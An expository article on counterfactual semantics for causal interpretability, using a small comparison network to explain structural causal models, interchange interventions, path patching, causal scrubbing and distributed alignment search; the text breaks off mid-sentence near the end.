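# Counterfactual semantics for causal interpretability of neural networks

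## Neural networks as causal models

Causal interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by changing values inside the network and recording the effect on its output. These networks include the large language models behind chatbots, which predict the next word of a text through a very long series of simple arithmetic steps. Researchers can inspect every step, but they usually lack an explanation that a person could follow, for instance of why a model refused one request and complied with another. Their explanations are often counterfactuals, which are conditionals whose "if" part is false, such as "if this internal value had been different, the network would have given a different answer".

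In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) begin with the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred if C had, and would not have occurred if C had not. They date the first signs of the current experiments to 2017 and 2018, when researchers began to alter activity inside networks directly, for example by forcing single neurons on or off. The approach spread after 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues published a way to score how much individual components of a language model contribute to a behaviour. Researchers often replace a component's activity with a value copied from another run of the same network, a method called activation patching or an interchange intervention.

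Explaining what such an experiment tests requires a definition of the counterfactual. Most researchers in the field use the definition from the theory of causal models that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed for medicine and the social sciences.

### A network as a chain of functions

A neural network computes its output in stages. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small feedforward network, one in which information flows only from input to output, as three functions:

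H₁ = f₁(X),  H₂ = f₂(H₁),  Y = f₃(H₂).

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are intermediate lists of numbers that the network computes, and Y is the output. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, each stage multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants called biases, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A common choice is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training determines the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. A unit's activation is the number it produces on a particular input. A run is one complete forward computation on one input, including the values of all the internal variables.

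A network small enough to work out by hand can serve as the example throughout. Its input is a single bit A. A hidden unit Z copies A, and so does a second hidden unit S. The output is

Y = 1 − ReLU(Z − S) − ReLU(S − Z).

At most one of the two ReLU terms can be positive, and it then equals the distance between Z and S. So Y is 1 exactly when Z equals S, and it drops to 0 when one of them is 0 and the other 1. There are only two inputs, hence two ordinary runs:

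| A | Z | S | ReLU(Z − S) | ReLU(S − Z) | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network outputs 1 for every input, so someone who saw only A and Y would have no reason to suspect that it contains a comparison. We will experiment on component Z. The bypass is the route through S, by which A reaches the output without passing through Z.

### Variables, mechanisms and noise

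A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables, each computed by a function of others and possibly of outside noise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal definition with four parts: exogenous variables U, which factors outside the model determine; endogenous variables V, which the model itself determines; a function for each endogenous variable, called its mechanism, that computes it from other variables; and a probability distribution over U. The exogenous variables are often called noise, but they stand for everything the model takes as given and need not be noisy in the everyday sense.

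Their first example is a game with two dice, U₁ and U₂, in which the players see only the sum X = U₁ + U₂ and the difference Y = U₁ − U₂. The dice are the noise and the two formulas are the mechanisms. The dice determine X and Y completely, so all the randomness in the model comes from the noise. The same is true of SCMs in general, at least those without loops.

A neural network fits this definition almost directly. In *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), the inputs of a multilayer perceptron are the exogenous variables, the activations are the endogenous variables, and the weights, biases and nonlinear functions determine the mechanisms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this framing as standard in the field and completes the model with a distribution over inputs, such as arithmetic problems or questions about a certain topic, which represents the behaviour that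 a researcher wants to explain. In an Alignment Forum post, Erik Jenner and colleagues say that a deterministic causal model without loops is the same thing as a fixed computational graph (a diagram of which operations feed into which), and that the two differ only in terminology and framing.

Writers do differ on where to put the input. Asiaee treats it as exogenous. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat it as an ordinary variable whose mechanism is a constant, and the experimenter overwrites that constant to feed the network a particular input. The second convention is handy when one wants to speak of changing the input in the same way as changing anything else. For the example network one can have both, by letting U stand for whatever chooses the input:

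A = U,  Z = A,  S = A,  Y = 1 − ReLU(Z − S) − ReLU(S − Z).

The choice of input is the only source of variation here. As Asiaee notes for the feedforward network, there is no further randomness inside: fix the input and the intervention, and every activation follows. (A language model that draws its next word at random does bring in more noise, and counterfactuals about its text need more than this.)

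Researchers have all the equations of a neural network, which is true of almost nothing else people model causally. A physician who writes down an SCM of a disease is guessing at mechanisms that nobody has seen in full. Bareinboim and colleagues regard a fully specified model as out of reach in most practical settings, but they allow for exceptions in sciences such as molecular biology or Newtonian physics, where a researcher who has the mechanisms can compute any causal quantity. A trained network is an even clearer exception because its mechanisms are stored in a file and, as Geiger and colleagues point out, experimenters can measure and set its variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with weather, brains or economies.

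A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes something of a paradox. One can explain any output of a neural network by working through the arithmetic, but this answers none of the questions people have, such as whether the model treats all groups fairly. Geiger and colleagues similarly say that the low-level causal facts are available but fail to produce understanding. Experiments are therefore a way to check shorter descriptions of the network against equations that are already known but too numerous to take in.

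### Interventions and the submodels they create

To intervene on a variable is to take it out of the hands of its usual mechanism. A hard intervention, written do(Z = z), replaces the function that computes Z by the constant z and leaves every other function as it was. The result is a new model, the submodel, with the same variables and the same noise. For do(Z = 0) in the example network, the submodel is

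A = U,  Z = 0,  S = A,  Y = 1 − ReLU(Z − S) − ReLU(S − Z).

Only the second equation has changed. Substituting Z = 0 gives Y = 1 − A, so the network now inverts its input, whereas before the intervention its output did not depend on its input. Under do(Z = 1), Y = A, so the network copies its input.

Observing X gives information about its causes, but setting X by intervention does not. In the dice example, a player who sees that the sum X is 2 can infer that both dice came up 1, so the difference is certainly 0. If the referee instead misreports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the submodel replaces the addition with the equation X = 2 without affecting the dice. The probability of a zero difference is then 1/6, the same as without the intervention.

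A hard intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. Setting a neuron to zero is one example, and so is any single act of setting it to another fixed number. A soft intervention replaces the mechanism with another function, as when someone swaps a group of units for a simpler formula.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* points out that intervening on a single neuron reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the architecture the researcher already had. The more informative questions are how much a change matters, on which inputs, and compared with what.

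### Computing what would have happened

A counterfactual concerns one particular case. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) starts with a driver who took Sepulveda Boulevard, a surface street in Los Angeles, spent an hour in traffic, and concludes that the freeway would have been faster. The driver is judging how long the freeway would have taken that same evening, with the same traffic and driving habits, rather than how long it takes on average. The hour on Sepulveda is evidence about the conditions that evening. A do-expression alone cannot express this judgment because it cannot distinguish the time the drive took from the time the other drive would have taken.

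Their solution is to read "had X been x" as an instruction to change the model as little as possible so that X = x comes out true. The smallest such change is the hard intervention, which replaces the equation for X with the constant x. For a situation u, meaning one full set of values for the noise, the counterfactual value Yₓ(u) is the value of Y found by solving the resulting submodel with the noise set to u. Every fully specified model therefore assigns a definite value to every counterfactual expressible in its variables. These values must also agree with what happened. If X was already x, setting it to x changes nothing, so Yₓ is the Y that occurred. Pearl and colleagues call this the consistency rule.

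Usually nobody knows u, which is why their recipe has a step before the intervention:

1. Abduction: use what was observed to infer the noise.
2. Action: replace the mechanism of the variable in the "if" part by the constant.
3. Prediction: solve the changed model with the inferred noise.

In one worked example, the time a student, Joe, spends in a remedial programme (X) affects his homework (H), and both affect his exam score (E). All three are measured in standard deviations from the average. The equations are H = 0.5X + U_H and E = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_E, and Joe has X = 0.5, H = 1 and E = 1.5. The counterfactual is the score Joe would have had if H had been 2. Abduction solves for the noise terms, giving U_H = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and U_E = 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. These represent other factors that affect Joe's homework and score, such as talent or a quiet house. Action replaces the homework equation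 with H = 2. Prediction then gives E = 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9, so Joe would have scored 1.9 instead of 1.5. This answer depends on the value of U_E, which in real life is only as accurate as the equations used to calculate it.

In a deterministic network with a known input, the first step, abduction, is trivial. The input is the noise, and together with the weights it determines everything that happens in the run, so there are no hidden factors to infer. Suppose the example network runs on A = 1 and we ask what Y would have been had Z been 0. Abduction gives U = 1, action sets Z = 0, and prediction gives S = 1 and Y = 0.

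Abduction becomes necessary again when the input is unknown. Suppose a fair coin chose the input and we know only that Y was 1. Both inputs are consistent with this, so abduction assigns each a probability of one half. Had Z been 0, Y would still have been 1 if the input was 0, but would have been 0 if the input was 1. The probability that Y would still have been 1 is therefore one half. If we also knew that A was 1, that probability would be 0.

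In this recipe, "had Z been 0" means that the input stays the same and Z is set to 0 regardless of its mechanism. Patching experiments use this reading. Another reading, called backtracking, keeps every mechanism and supposes that the input had been different. A would then have been 0, and Y would have been 1.

### Pearl's ladder

Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs, which Bareinboim and colleagues describe as seeing, doing and imagining. Association concerns what can be inferred about one variable from observing another. Intervention concerns what happens across a population when a variable is set to a chosen value. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a particular case where something else actually happened.

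*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to a language model that refuses some requests and complies with others. The paper's questions, slightly reworded, are listed below next to the corresponding questions for the example network. The questions for the example network assume that a fair coin flip determines the input.

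| Rung | A language model that sometimes refuses | The example network | Answer for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusals? | Over ordinary runs, does the value of Z tell one anything about Y? | No, Y is always 1 |
| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? | With Z held at 0 in every run, how often is Y equal to 1? | In half of the runs |
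| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change to the activations would have made it refuse? | In the run on A = 1, what would Y have been had Z been 0? | 0 |

Each rung gives a different answer for the example network. Y never varies, so a researcher who looked only for correlations would drop Z from consideration. Intervening over all inputs shows that Z matters, but the figure of one half is an average of a run in which Y stays at 1 and a run in which it falls to 0. Identifying which run is which requires counterfactuals.

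In most sciences, the rungs also differ in what evidence can answer their questions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one rung almost always leave questions on higher rungs open, and they illustrate the top rung with an invented drug. In their example, 74% of patients who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who don't, because physicians mostly give it to people with a natural resistance to the disease. Yet only 25% would survive if everybody took the drug, against 40% if nobody did. Of the patients who went untreated and died, about 2% would have survived with the drug. No experiment can measure that last figure directly, because nobody can go back and treat those patients. Bareinboim and colleagues could compute it only because they had written the model themselves.

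Researchers who study a neural network know its mechanisms and, unlike physicians, can rerun the same case with one thing changed. Joshi and colleagues warn that counterfactual claims about language models remain "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. This warning hardly applies to a claim about a specified activation in a deterministic run on a stored input, because a second run settles the claim. Joshi and colleagues accept that such a result justifies concluding that, for this forward pass, the intervention would have caused refusal. The warning does apply when the supposed cause is a human concept such as honesty or toxicity, because no known equation specifies which activations carry the concept, so researchers don't know exactly which variable to set. It also applies when someone generalizes from one prompt to prompts that nobody has tested.

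### A first patch by hand

So far we have not specified where the 0 that replaced Z comes from. In a patching experiment, we copy it from another run. The base input is the input to the patched run, and the source input is the input to the run that supplies the copied value. Suppose the base input is A = 1 and the source input is A = 0.

First run the network on the source. Z takes the value 0, and the experimenter stores it. Then start the run on the base. S copies the input and becomes 1. Z would become 1 as well, but the experimenter writes the stored 0 in its place. The output unit now receives Z = 0 and S = 1, so that Z − S = −1, which ReLU turns into 0, and S − Z = 1, which ReLU leaves at 1. Hence

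Y = 1 − 0 − 1 = 0.

Y is 1 on every ordinary input, but the patch makes it 0. The opposite patch, with base A = 0 and source A = 1, gives Z = 1, S = 0 and again Y = 0. Copying Z from a run on the same input changes nothing, as the consistency rule requires.

A world is an assignment of values to all the variables of a model, so each run, patched or not, is a world. The patched world has A = 1, Z = 0, S = 1 and Y = 0. It shares A and S with the base run and Z with the source run, but its output occurs in neither. Jenner and colleagues illustrate the same idea by colouring one input blue and the other red, and drawing the output after the patch as a mixture. The LessWrong post *comparing across possible worlds* uses the image of a surgical transplant from one world into another.

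Some mixtures are easier to interpret than others. The Stanford post gives the example of an algorithm that adds three numbers by first summing two of them. On the input 1, 3, 5, the intermediate sum is 4 and the total is 9. If the 4 is replaced by 9, the intermediate sum from a run on 4, 5, 6, the total becomes 14. The input 4, 5, 5 gives the same intermediate sum and total without patching, so one can interpret the patched run as standing in for a run on that input. A patched run of the example network with Z = 0 and S = 1 can't be interpreted this way, because Z and S are equal on every input unless one of them is patched.

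The same worry applies to large networks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common intervention techniques often push a network's internal states away from those that occur naturally. Some of these departures are harmless, but others activate pathways that are otherwise dormant. In the example, one can see from the equations that the output unit compares Z with S and that the patch made the comparison fail. Nobody can trace the cause this way in a network with billions of weights, where the same drop in output might reflect either a component's role in normal operation or the network's response to a state it never otherwise enters.

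The wording of the result hides a further difficulty. "Had Z been 0, Y would have been 0" and "had Z been what it is on input 0, while the input remained 1, Y would have been 0" describe the same experiment and result. The second sentence refers to two inputs, but the submodel for do(Z = 0) includes only one. Its equation Z = 0 would be the same whether the experimenter took the value from a run on input 0 or chose it arbitrarily.

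## How interchange interventions are defined

Geiger and colleagues formally define interchange interventions in the 2025 journal version of their paper, building on definitions of a model and of the ways to change one. Their definition includes the run that supplies the copied value. Their term is narrower than "activation patching", which researchers use for almost any overwriting of a network's internal values, including with zeros or with averages over many inputs. In an interchange intervention, the new values always come from runs of the same network.

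### Models and ways of changing them

A deterministic causal model here is an SCM without noise or probabilities. Each variable's mechanism is formally a function of all the variables, but it usually depends on only a few, called the variable's parents. Z is a parent of Y if changing Z while holding everything else fixed can change the output of Y's mechanism. The mechanisms therefore determine the arrows in the causal diagram.

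A solution of a model M assigns a value to every variable so that all the equations hold. A model without loops has exactly one solution, written Solve(M). If we overwrite the input A with 1, the solution of the example network is A = 1, Z = 1, S = 1, Y = 1, which are the values the network computes when run on that input.

A hard intervention is a list of constants, such as {Z = 0} or {Z = 0, S = 1}, and a soft intervention is a list of new functions.

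Geiger and colleagues add a more general operation, the interventional, which takes the old mechanism and returns a new one. They illustrate it with a variable X that holds a digit and a variable Y that is true when X is greater than 5. A hard intervention might set Y to true. A soft intervention might replace Y's rule so that Y is true when X is at most 5. An interventional might negate whatever rule Y already has. On the original model, this soft intervention and this interventional have the same effect. Applying the soft intervention again changes nothing, but applying the interventional again restores the original rule.

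Interventionals are useful when an experimenter wants to overwrite part of a value. Suppose a mechanism computes a whole number, and an interventional fixes its tens digit at 9. The new mechanism returns 397 where the old one would have returned 347, and 592 instead of 512. A hard intervention would replace the other digits too. A soft intervention could preserve them only if the experimenter wrote the old formula into the new function.

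An interventional can turn a model into any other model with the same variables, so Geiger and colleagues single out families of interventionals that behave like hard interventions in two ways. If two of them have different targets, their order makes no difference, and if they have the same target, the later one replaces the earlier one. Fixing digits meets both conditions, so one can treat each digit as a variable. Negation fails the second condition because a second negation undoes the first instead of replacing it.

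### Reading the constants off another run

Let s be a source input and X the set of variables to patch. The interchange intervention is the hard intervention

IntInv(M, s, X) = the values of X in Solve(Mₛ),

where Mₛ is the network with its input set to s. For the patch worked by hand earlier, IntInv(M, 0, Z) = {Z = 0}. The experimenter then sets the input to the base, applies this list and solves the network again. The base input does not occur in the definition, so the same constants work with any base.

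An interchange intervention may use several sources, each supplying a different group of variables. If Z comes from the run on 0 and S from the run on 1, the list is {Z = 0, S = 1}, and Y is 0 for any base input because A can no longer affect Y. If Z and S both come from the run on 0, they agree and Y is 1. An experiment with k sources takes k + 1 runs, one for each source and one for the patched network. An unpatched run on the base is only for comparison.

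In a recursive interchange intervention, a source run may itself be a patched run, so the intervention can write in values that no ordinary run produces. In the example network, let R₁ = ReLU(Z − S) and R₂ = ReLU(S − Z), so that Y = 1 − R₁ − R₂. R₁ and R₂ are 0 on both inputs, so an ordinary interchange intervention can only write a 0 into R₂. But if we run the network on input 1 with Z taken from the run on input 0, then S − Z = 1 and R₂ = 1. Copying R₂ from this patched run into a run on input 0, where Z and S are both 0, changes Y from 1 to 0.

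### Swapping part of a vector

The definitions so far copy whole variables, which is a problem if a network spreads one piece of information over several units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes two bits and should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the input rotated by 20 degrees:

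H₁ = 0.94X₁ − 0.34X₂,  H₂ = 0.34X₁ + 0.94X₂.

It answers "true" when H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 is positive, which happens only for the input (1, 1).

To test whether H₁ holds the first bit, we can use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If H₁ held the first bit and H₂ the second, copying H₁ from the source would make both bits 1, and the network would output "true".

| | H₁ | H₂ | H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
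|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run on (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source run on (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base run with H₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base run with the first rotated coordinate from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Copying H₁ fails. A distributed interchange intervention changes coordinates before it copies anything:

1. Rotate the hidden values of both runs back by 20 degrees. The base gives (0, 1) and the source gives (1, 1).
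2. Replace the first coordinate of the base with that of the source, which gives (1, 1).
3. Rotate the result forward again to get H₁ = 0.60 and H₂ = 1.28, and let the network continue from there.

The network now outputs "true". The patched values match the source run exactly only because the two inputs have the same second bit. Rotating the failed patch back gives about (0.88, 0.68), which is not a pair of bits. The network represents the two bits along separate directions, neither of which lines up with a hidden unit.

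Written out for one source s, the new mechanism for the hidden units H is

H = R⁻¹(the kept coordinates of R(H on the base), with the swapped coordinates of R(H on s)),

where R is any change of coordinates that one can reverse. The hidden units still depend on the base input through the coordinates that the experimenter left alone. For this reason Geiger, Wu and colleagues described the operation as a soft intervention. The later journal article classes it as an interventional, since it runs the old mechanism and edits the result, much like fixing one digit of a number.

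### Different inputs on different paths

Copying the value of Z from one run into another changes the input to every unit that receives Z. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that this kind of patch cannot show whether one component affects another directly or through a third. Path patching sends the copied value only through chosen connections.

In the example network, Z feeds both R₁ and R₂. Let the base be 1 and the source 0. If only R₁ receives the Z copied from the source, then R₁ = ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 and R₂ = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, so Y stays at 1. If only R₂ receives it, then R₂ = ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 and Y drops to 0. So for this pair of inputs, the whole effect of patching Z runs through R₂. If the base and source are swapped, it runs through R₁.

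Path patching first appeared in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a ring to". The components of interest were attention heads, which move information from one word position to another. To test whether one head, the sender, directly affects another, the receiver, the procedure uses four runs:

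1. Run the model on the source sentence and store the activations.
2. Run it on the base sentence and store those too.
3. Run it on the base again with the sender's output taken from the source and every other head frozen at its base value. Record what the receiver gets.
4. Run it on the base once more, with the receiver's input set to the recorded value and nothing else frozen.

Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks the indirect routes through them. In Geiger and colleagues' terms, this procedure is a recursive interchange intervention, because the value written into the fourth run comes from a run that was itself patched. The study averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

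Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single connections to any set of paths. Their trick is to rewrite the network as a tree, duplicating every part that more than one later part uses, until each path from input to output starts from its own copy of the input. For the example network this gives

Y = 1 − ReLU(a₁ − a₂) − ReLU(a₃ − a₄),

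where a₁ and a₄ reach the output through Z, and a₂ and a₃ through S. An ordinary run gives all four the same value. Patching Z means giving the source value to a₁ and a₄, and patching only the connection from Z to R₂ means giving it to a₄ alone. Every experiment of this kind comes down to deciding which copies get the base input and which get the source, so two inputs are enough however many paths there are.

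They used it to test a standard account of how a small language model continues repeated text, for instance by completing "N" as "Nathan" when the name has already appeared. According to this account, the model relies on a few paths through two attention heads. They kept the base text on those paths and fed a random text to all the other paths through the two heads. The account scored 28%, on a scale where 0% means it does no better than assuming the two heads are irrelevant and 100% means it reproduces the model's error on every example. Adding further paths, for example to let the heads use several recent words instead of one, raised the score to 73.5%. They patched what should not matter and expected no change in the output, whereas researchers using an interchange intervention usually patch what should matter and predict how the output will change.

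All these methods need new runs for every component or path tested, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes attribution patching, which instead estimates the effects from gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each activation. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all the components, but the estimates are only linear approximations.

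Causal scrubbing, by contrast, mixes many inputs in a single evaluation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* starts from a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter and what each represents, then replaces every activation that can be replaced under that hypothesis. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network takes three numbers and checks whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Under this hypothesis, unit A checks the first number, unit B checks the second, unit D combines the two checks, and unit C, which also feeds D, is irrelevant. Then A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C's activation could come from any input.

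The procedure works backwards from the output. For each relevant parent of a unit, it draws a random input that agrees with the current one on whatever the parent supposedly represents, then repeats the step for that parent's own parents. All the irrelevant parents of a unit share one random input. In the example, A takes its first number from one input and its other two from a second, B also uses two inputs, and C uses a fifth, so D combines values from five inputs. If each relevant unit has two relevant parents, the number of draws doubles with every further layer. The researcher repeats the procedure many times and checks whether the network performs as well on average as before.

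Redwood Research prefers random activations to zeros because calling C irrelevant means only that it carries no useful information about the particular input. The network might still rely on C staying within its usual range, so setting C to zero could disrupt the network even if the hypothesis is true.

Geiger and colleagues restate the procedure with the sharing reversed. Each irrelevant parent gets its own random input, and the relevant parents of a unit share one. This can change whether a hypothesis passes. For example, one hypothesis about the example network is that neither Z nor S matters to Y. Suppose the inputs are drawn by a fair coin. Under Redwood Research's rule, Z and S come from the same random input, so they stay equal, Y stays at 1 and the hypothesis passes. Under the restated rule, they come from separate inputs and differ half the time, so Y is often 0 and the hypothesis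 fails. Either result is defensible, because the output is the same on every input, but the network keeps it constant by comparing Z and S, which the hypothesis omits.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

To use a patched network's output as evidence for an explanation, a researcher needs a prediction of what the output should be. In causal abstraction, the prediction comes from a second, simpler causal model, called the high-level model, which is an algorithm that a person can follow. An alignment connects this algorithm to the network. For each variable in the algorithm, it specifies a group of network variables and a translation from the group's values into values of that variable. The groups do not overlap, and network variables that correspond to nothing in the algorithm go into a leftover group.

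The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if two routes always lead to the same place. One can patch the network, solve it and translate the result, or one can translate the patch, apply it to the algorithm and solve that. In symbols, for a network L, an algorithm H and every intervention i that the alignment covers,

τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H with ω(i)),

where τ translates complete assignments of values and ω translates interventions.

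Geiger and colleagues work through this for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes E₁, whether the first pair is equal, then E₂, whether the second is, and returns True when E₁ equals E₂. They built a network by hand to carry out this algorithm. It represents each shape by two numbers, (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. For each pair, four hidden units hold the differences between the two shapes' numbers, with a separate unit for each direction of difference, as with R₁ and R₂ in the example network. The four values sum to 0 if the shapes match and to a positive number if they don't. For a triangle and a square, two of the units hold 1.494 and 0.123 and the others hold 0, for a total of 1.617. Later layers use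 these differences to compute whether E₁ equals E₂.

The alignment pairs E₁ with the first four hidden units and E₂ with the other four. In the matched experiment, we copy the value of E₂ in the algorithm and the values of its four units in the network from the same source.

| | Input | Units for pair 1, total | E₁ | Units for pair 2, total | E₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | 0 | True | 1.617 | False | False |
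| Source | square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | 1.581 | False | 0 | True | False |
| Patched | as in the base | 0 | True | 0 | True | True |

Both ordinary runs end in False, but the patched run ends in True, in both the algorithm and the network. If we copy the units for the first pair instead, the totals are 1.581 and 1.617, E₁ and E₂ are both False, and the answer is again True. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source and 531,441 ways to combine a base with two. Geiger and colleagues provide code confirming that the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

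Networks that learn from data rarely match an algorithm this well, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of matched interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, this is just ordinary accuracy. Using different inputs makes the test stricter. Suppose we explain the example network with an algorithm that copies the input to V and always outputs 1, and we align V with Z. The algorithm matches the network on both ordinary inputs. But it matches on only two of the four combinations of base and source, because the network outputs 0 when the base and source differ, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 50%. An algorithm that outputs 1 only when V equals the input matches the network on all four.

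The figure also depends on which combinations the researcher tests. If the base and source had the same bit in nine out of ten combinations, the algorithm that always outputs 1 would score 90%.

Nobody knows in advance which units in a trained network to align with which variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues address this with distributed alignment search, which leaves the network unchanged and adjusts a rotation of the coordinates until distributed interchange interventions produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis, with one set of coordinates for each high-level variable and another for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

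One experiment tested the method on a network that had learned hierarchical equality from examples. Assigning eight of the first hidden layer's sixteen dimensions to E₁ and the other eight to E₂ gave 100% accuracy, while the best alignment found without a rotation reached 73%. In the third layer, no alignment did much better than chance, probably because the network has already combined the two comparisons by then.

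A second experiment used the language model BERT, further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The researchers again found an alignment with 100% accuracy, for an algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But the part of the network aligned with this variable split almost perfectly into two parts, each holding the identity of one word. BERT could therefore have been storing the two words there instead of the relation between them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score means that all the interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network, so a different explanation might score just as well.

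### Internal values without a reading

Researchers choose how to translate inputs and outputs, but they usually have no independent way of knowing what a pattern of hidden activity stands for. Geiger and colleagues therefore build that part of the alignment from ordinary runs. They run the network and the algorithm on the same input, and translate the network's hidden values into the algorithm's high-level value. In the handcrafted network, the four units for a pair take seven different patterns over the nine possible pairs of shapes. The pattern of all zeros translates to True. The other six, one for each ordered pair of different shapes, translate to False, and patterns outside these seven have no translation.

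The construction fails if two inputs produce the same hidden values but different values of the high-level variable. Suppose we tried to align R₁ in the example network with a variable that copies the input. R₁ is 0 on both inputs, so the translation would have to map 0 to both 0 and 1, which is impossible. In such a case, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

The same construction limits which patches one can interpret. Only values that occur on some input have a translation, so the alignment covers interchange interventions, which copy such values, but not arbitrary settings of the hidden units. Even an interchange intervention can give later units values that they take on no input. For example, copying Z from a run on 1 into a run on 0 gives Z a value it normally takes, but makes R₁ equal to 1, which happens on no input. If an algorithm had a variable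 aligned to R₁, that value would have no translation.

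## What a single-world intervention leaves out

Setting up an interchange intervention requires a base input and a source input, but the resulting hard intervention is only a list of constants and contains neither input. The LessWrong post *comparing across possible worlds* lists this as a limitation of SCMs. It objects that an interchange intervention compares two computation traces (the records of two runs), whereas Pearl's do "operates on a single world". It recommends using counterfactual spaces instead. In this 2026 formalism, every outcome has one entry for each world.

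The post's complaint is only two sentences long, so it could be about how a patched run works, averages over many patches, or the limits of Pearl's theory as a whole.

### A single pair of inputs

Suppose again that the base is 1 and the source is 0. Only the number 0 passes from the source run to the patched run, which solves the submodel for do(A = 1, Z = 0). Extra sources, including sources that are themselves patched runs, only add constants. The complaint therefore fails as a claim about execution.

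*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), a general theory of how detailed models relate to simpler ones, likewise places interchange interventions on Pearl's interventional rung, alongside ordinary do-interventions and below counterfactual queries. It also makes clear where the second input went. One first deletes the mechanism of Z and leaves Z open, as an extra input to the network. The example network then computes

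g(a, z) = 1 − |z − a|,

where a is the input bit and z is whatever value someone feeds into Z. An interchange query fills the open slot with the value that Z takes on a second input, a′:

F(a, a′) = g(a, Z(a′)) = 1 − |a′ − a|.

F takes one argument from each run, the base a and the source a′, and equals 1 when they agree and 0 when they differ. Once the experimenter picks a source, say a′ = 0, F reduces to g(a, 0), which is what the network computes under do(Z = 0). In general, a query with n sources takes n + 1 copies of the input.

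Researchers do compare the patched output with the output on the base input, but that comparison doesn't require a joint description of the two worlds. A drug trial also compares two groups, and subtracting one survival rate from the other requires only the rate in each group. With a fixed pair of inputs, a joint description adds nothing, because the base run is certain to give 1 and the patched run is certain to give 0, so the outcomes can combine in only one way. A joint description can add information only when the outcomes in both worlds vary.

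### Averages over many pairs

Researchers usually report an average, such as interchange intervention accuracy, over many combinations of base and source. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) define an intervention as a base prompt paired with a source prompt, and average over a distribution of such pairs.

In the example network, let the base bit and the source bit each be 0 or 1 with equal probability. How often they agree depends on their coupling, which is a joint distribution over the two bits that preserves these individual probabilities. The table compares three couplings.

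| Base a | Source a′ | Patched Y | Probability if the bits always agree | Probability if they are independent | Probability if they always differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Share of runs with Y = 1** | | | **1** | **1/2** | **0** |

The value inserted into Z is the source bit, so in all three experiments it is 0 or 1 equally often. No one could tell the experiments apart from the inserted values without the bases. But the patch never changes the output in the first experiment and always changes it in the third.

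Now suppose we describe the experiment as a single-world intervention that replaces the mechanism of Z with a fair coin, tossed independently of the input. The coin has the right distribution, but Y is then 1 in half of the runs, which is correct only for the middle case. Setting Z to a constant also makes Y equal to 1 for half of the inputs, under do(Z = 0) and under do(Z = 1), so any mixture of the two that ignores the input gives one half as well.

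A little algebra locates the loss. For bits,

1 − |a′ − a| = 1 − a − a′ + 2aa′.

Under every coupling, a and a′ each average 1/2, so the average of Y is twice the average of the product aa′. That product averages 1/2 when the bits always agree, 1/4 when they are independent and 0 when they always differ. The product appears in the formula because the bypass carries the base bit to the output unit, where it combines with the patched value. If Y depended on Z alone, or were the sum of a term in Z and a term in S, the coupling would not affect the average.

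The average patched output for any coupling is

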